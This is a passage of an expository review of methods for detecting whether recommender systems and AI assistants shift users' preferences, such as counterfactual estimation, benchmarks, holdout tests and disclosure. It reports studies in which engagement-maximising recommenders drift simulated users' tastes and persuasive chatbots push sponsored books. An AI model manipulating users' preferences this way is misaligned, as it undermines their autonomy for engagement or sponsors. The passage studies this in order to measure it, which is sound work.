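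Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. Which recommendations people accepted is "essentially unknowable without direct human interviews", so the method uses a single number, α, instead, and they set it to 1 for all the real data. They also assume that the recommender has not come to dominate the ratings, which is the case that would worry us most. A strong pattern may reflect a strong taste, and the method would shrink it anyway. The researchers call the true ratings a "convenient fiction", and their version of these ratings includes the influence of friends and advertising.

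Neither reweighting nor subtraction can undo a real preference shift. As in the two-topic example, reweighting recovers only how users respond today, including any change that the system caused. Sinha and colleagues' model holds true preferences fixed while the loop runs, so it cannot represent a taste that the loop created. If the meal planner came to love lentils, the method would either keep the high rating as if they had always loved them, or remove it as if they still did not.

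### Estimating what a user would otherwise have liked

To measure a real shift, we need to estimate the preferences the user would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to do this for recommender systems. The network takes the lists of items each user saw and the choices they made, and learns to infer the user's current preferences by predicting their next choice. It can then simulate how the same user's preferences would change under a different recommender. They also describe a version that estimates a user's initial preferences from later behaviour and replays the history with another recommender. For the meal planner, that would mean estimating what the user would like now if the assistant had started with risotto in week one.

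The researchers compare the result with "safe shifts", meaning changes that they are willing to trust. The simplest safe shift is no change from the initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, meaning how preferences would change if the recommendations were random. The distance between the system's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe) ]

where xₜ is the item the user chose at time t, uₜ is their preferences under the system, and the product xₜ·uₜ is how much they value the item. If the user now values each week's dinner at 8, but would have valued it at 5 without the system, the distance after five weeks is 15. The measure considers only items that the user chose, so it would miss a user who lost all interest in risotto because it never came up.

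Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| What the recommender maximised | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
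| Long-term engagement, with the safe shifts as a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement did best when judged by its users' current preferences, but what they chose was worthless when judged by the preferences they started with. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company would notice. Estimating preferences from behaviour, as a real company would have to, made the unpenalised recommender look better than it was (1.28 by initial preferences instead of −0.08), but the estimates still ranked the two long-term recommenders correctly.

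The researchers gave these simulated users preferences that could drift to states where they were easier to satisfy, so that manipulation would be rewarded. The method also needs an assumption about how people turn preferences into choices. Different sets of preferences can produce the same choices, so predicting someone's choices well doesn't guarantee a good estimate of what they like. And if nobody in the data ever saw a risotto, the network's estimate of the effect of seeing one is only a guess.

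Random recommendation is a questionable baseline. Carroll and colleagues want to know how preferences would change if a person could consider everything available and had full control, and they use random lists as a practical stand-in. But the lists still come from a catalogue that somebody compiled. If 70% of the recipes in an app are high in protein, most random suggestions will be too, and repeated exposure could make users like high-protein food more. In the simulation, random recommendations also changed users' preferences. Random lists also differ from what people would encounter without the system. Without the assistant, the meal planner would probably have cooked what their parents cooked or what was on offer at the supermarket.

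Any measure of influence depends on the baseline, so it seems better to use several. A company could compare its meal-planning assistant with random dinners, with the user's own cooking before they signed up, and with a menu written by a dietitian. If all three comparisons showed the assistant moving people towards protein, the choice of baseline would hardly matter. If only one did, the claim of influence would depend on a judgement about which baseline is fair.

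### Benchmarks that record why a preference changed

Real logs almost never show why someone's preferences changed, so methods that try to infer the cause are hard to check. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by generating the causes first. Its program creates a simulated user, changes the user's preferences through a life event, and then writes six months of conversations that mention the event but not the new preference. For example, one user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then wants direct answers.

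The benchmark asks 4,245 questions about 360 such users, each with five possible answers. Where a preference has changed, one of the wrong answers fits the old preference. The best of 25 models scored 52.8%, and all 25 picked the outdated answer more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points.

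In HorizonBench, however, only life events change preferences, never the assistant's suggestions, so a model could score 100% without being able to recognise a preference it had produced itself. The same program could presumably generate some users who come to like something because the assistant kept proposing it and others who like it for their own reasons, to test whether a model can tell them apart.

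To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, at least two of the six ratings had moved by three points or more on a seven-point scale. The researchers did not compare these results with weeks in which nothing happened, so some of the movement may be careless answering. Still, the result suggests that a company tracking users over several months will see large changes unrelated to its product.

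### Withdrawing the suggestion or reversing it

An assistant can also stop making the suggestion and see what the user does. Or it can open with a different dinner, so that protein becomes the option the user has to ask for. The possible histories behind the five acceptances predict different results:

| What lies behind the acceptances | If the assistant only asks "what would you like?" | If it opens with pasta |
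|---|---|---|
| The user came to like protein | Mostly chooses protein | Asks for protein |
| The user believes protein keeps them full | Chooses protein while the belief lasts | Asks for protein |
| Accepting was convenient | Often chooses something else | Accepts pasta |
| The user always liked protein | Mostly chooses protein | Asks for protein |
| The user agrees to any sensible plan | Could choose anything | Accepts pasta |

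One user's answers can therefore show whether a preference now lasts without the prompt, but not whether the taste was acquired or original, because both kinds last. To distinguish those, the company needs the holdout group. Suppose it stops all protein suggestions, and four weeks later 45% of the formerly prompted users still choose protein, against 30% of the holdout group. The gap has shrunk from 45 points to 15, so 15 points are the lasting effect and the other 30 needed the prompt. Life events should affect both groups about equally, so they don't bias the comparison.

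The effect of a single repeated claim takes about a month to mostly wear off, so a test after one week could mistake a fading belief for a lasting preference. The assistant must also stop using what it has stored. Otherwise the two groups would keep getting different suggestions, as they did after the sleep reminders. The meal-planning company would have to remove "prefers high-protein meals" from the profile, or the assistant would probably start praising lentils again.

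A company can test the effect of a line about the user in an assistant's memory without involving users, by asking the assistant the same question with and without the line. It should also test an irrelevant line. In Cahyono's experiments, one model made unstated assumptions about the user in about half of its answers when its memory described the user as anxious, and just as often when its memory held three irrelevant facts. Without that comparison, Cahyono might have attributed the assumptions to the description of the user as anxious.

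Reversing the frame can separate the user's own leaning (v in the earlier model of framing) from the push of the wording (f). Suppose that users accept 84% of plans when the assistant describes them as hitting a protein target, and 2% when it uses an equally strong opposite wording. On the bell curve of daily moods, these rates correspond to leanings of +1 and −2. The midpoint, −0.5, is v, and half the distance between them, 1.5, is f. With neutral wording, users would accept about 31%. The calculation assumes that the two wordings push equally hard, which is hard to check, and it needs far more answers than one user gives in a few Sundays. A single user's answers are still informative if they keep choosing protein under both wordings, since the push of the wording can't plausibly explain both results.

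### Telling the user and asking again

None of these tests covers approval. To test for it, the assistant could tell the user that it first suggested protein because the plan was popular, that it had opened with protein every week since, and that it had never offered a risotto. It would then describe some alternatives and ask again. This is close to a practical version of Colburn's test for covert influence, which checks whether an influence still explains a preference once the person knows about it.

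Salvi and colleagues ran a similar test. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot only listed sponsored books first, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the group that had used an ordinary search page.

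The figures don't show that most people endorsed their choice, because they include many people who had picked an unsponsored book and learned nothing troubling about it. Where the chatbot persuaded most freely, perhaps 21 of every 100 people kept a sponsored book, so if all the changes of mind came from people who had picked one, nearly a quarter of them gave it up. People were also offered a dollar instead of another book, so someone could prefer a different novel and still keep the one they had.

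Disclosure may also come too late. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a test of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in an AI's advice. Even after a debriefing, people who saw the advice without the interface intended to rely on the advice more (3.63 on average) than people who used the interface did before being debriefed (3.23). General disclosures, like the warnings in the writing experiments, seem weaker still. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports that warning 669 writers about AI's tendency to distort opinions did not reliably change how often they preferred the AI's version of their text to their own. A specific history of what the assistant suggested might work better, but nobody seems to have tested one on a preference that built up over weeks.

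Just asking people whether a suggestion influenced them is unlikely to work. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them that way, and that they influenced even people who had marked them as unhelpful. The paper proposes showing people afterwards which source had influenced them most. Christman's worry would still apply, because the assistant may have shaped the standards by which the user reacts to this information. It would help if someone other than the assistant asked after a few weeks without suggestions, once the user had cooked some of the alternatives.

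Asking people about a preference can also change it. In 1993 the marketing researcher Vicki Morwitz and colleagues showed that asking people whether they intended to buy a car or a computer made them more likely to buy one. In 2008 Gaston Godin and colleagues found that people who had filled in a survey about blood donation were more likely to give blood. A user who has never thought about protein but says "yes, I suppose I do like eating this way" may start to act on that answer, and the assistant will record another acceptance. To measure this effect, the company could ask a random half of its users whether they approve, and compare what the two halves cook a month later.
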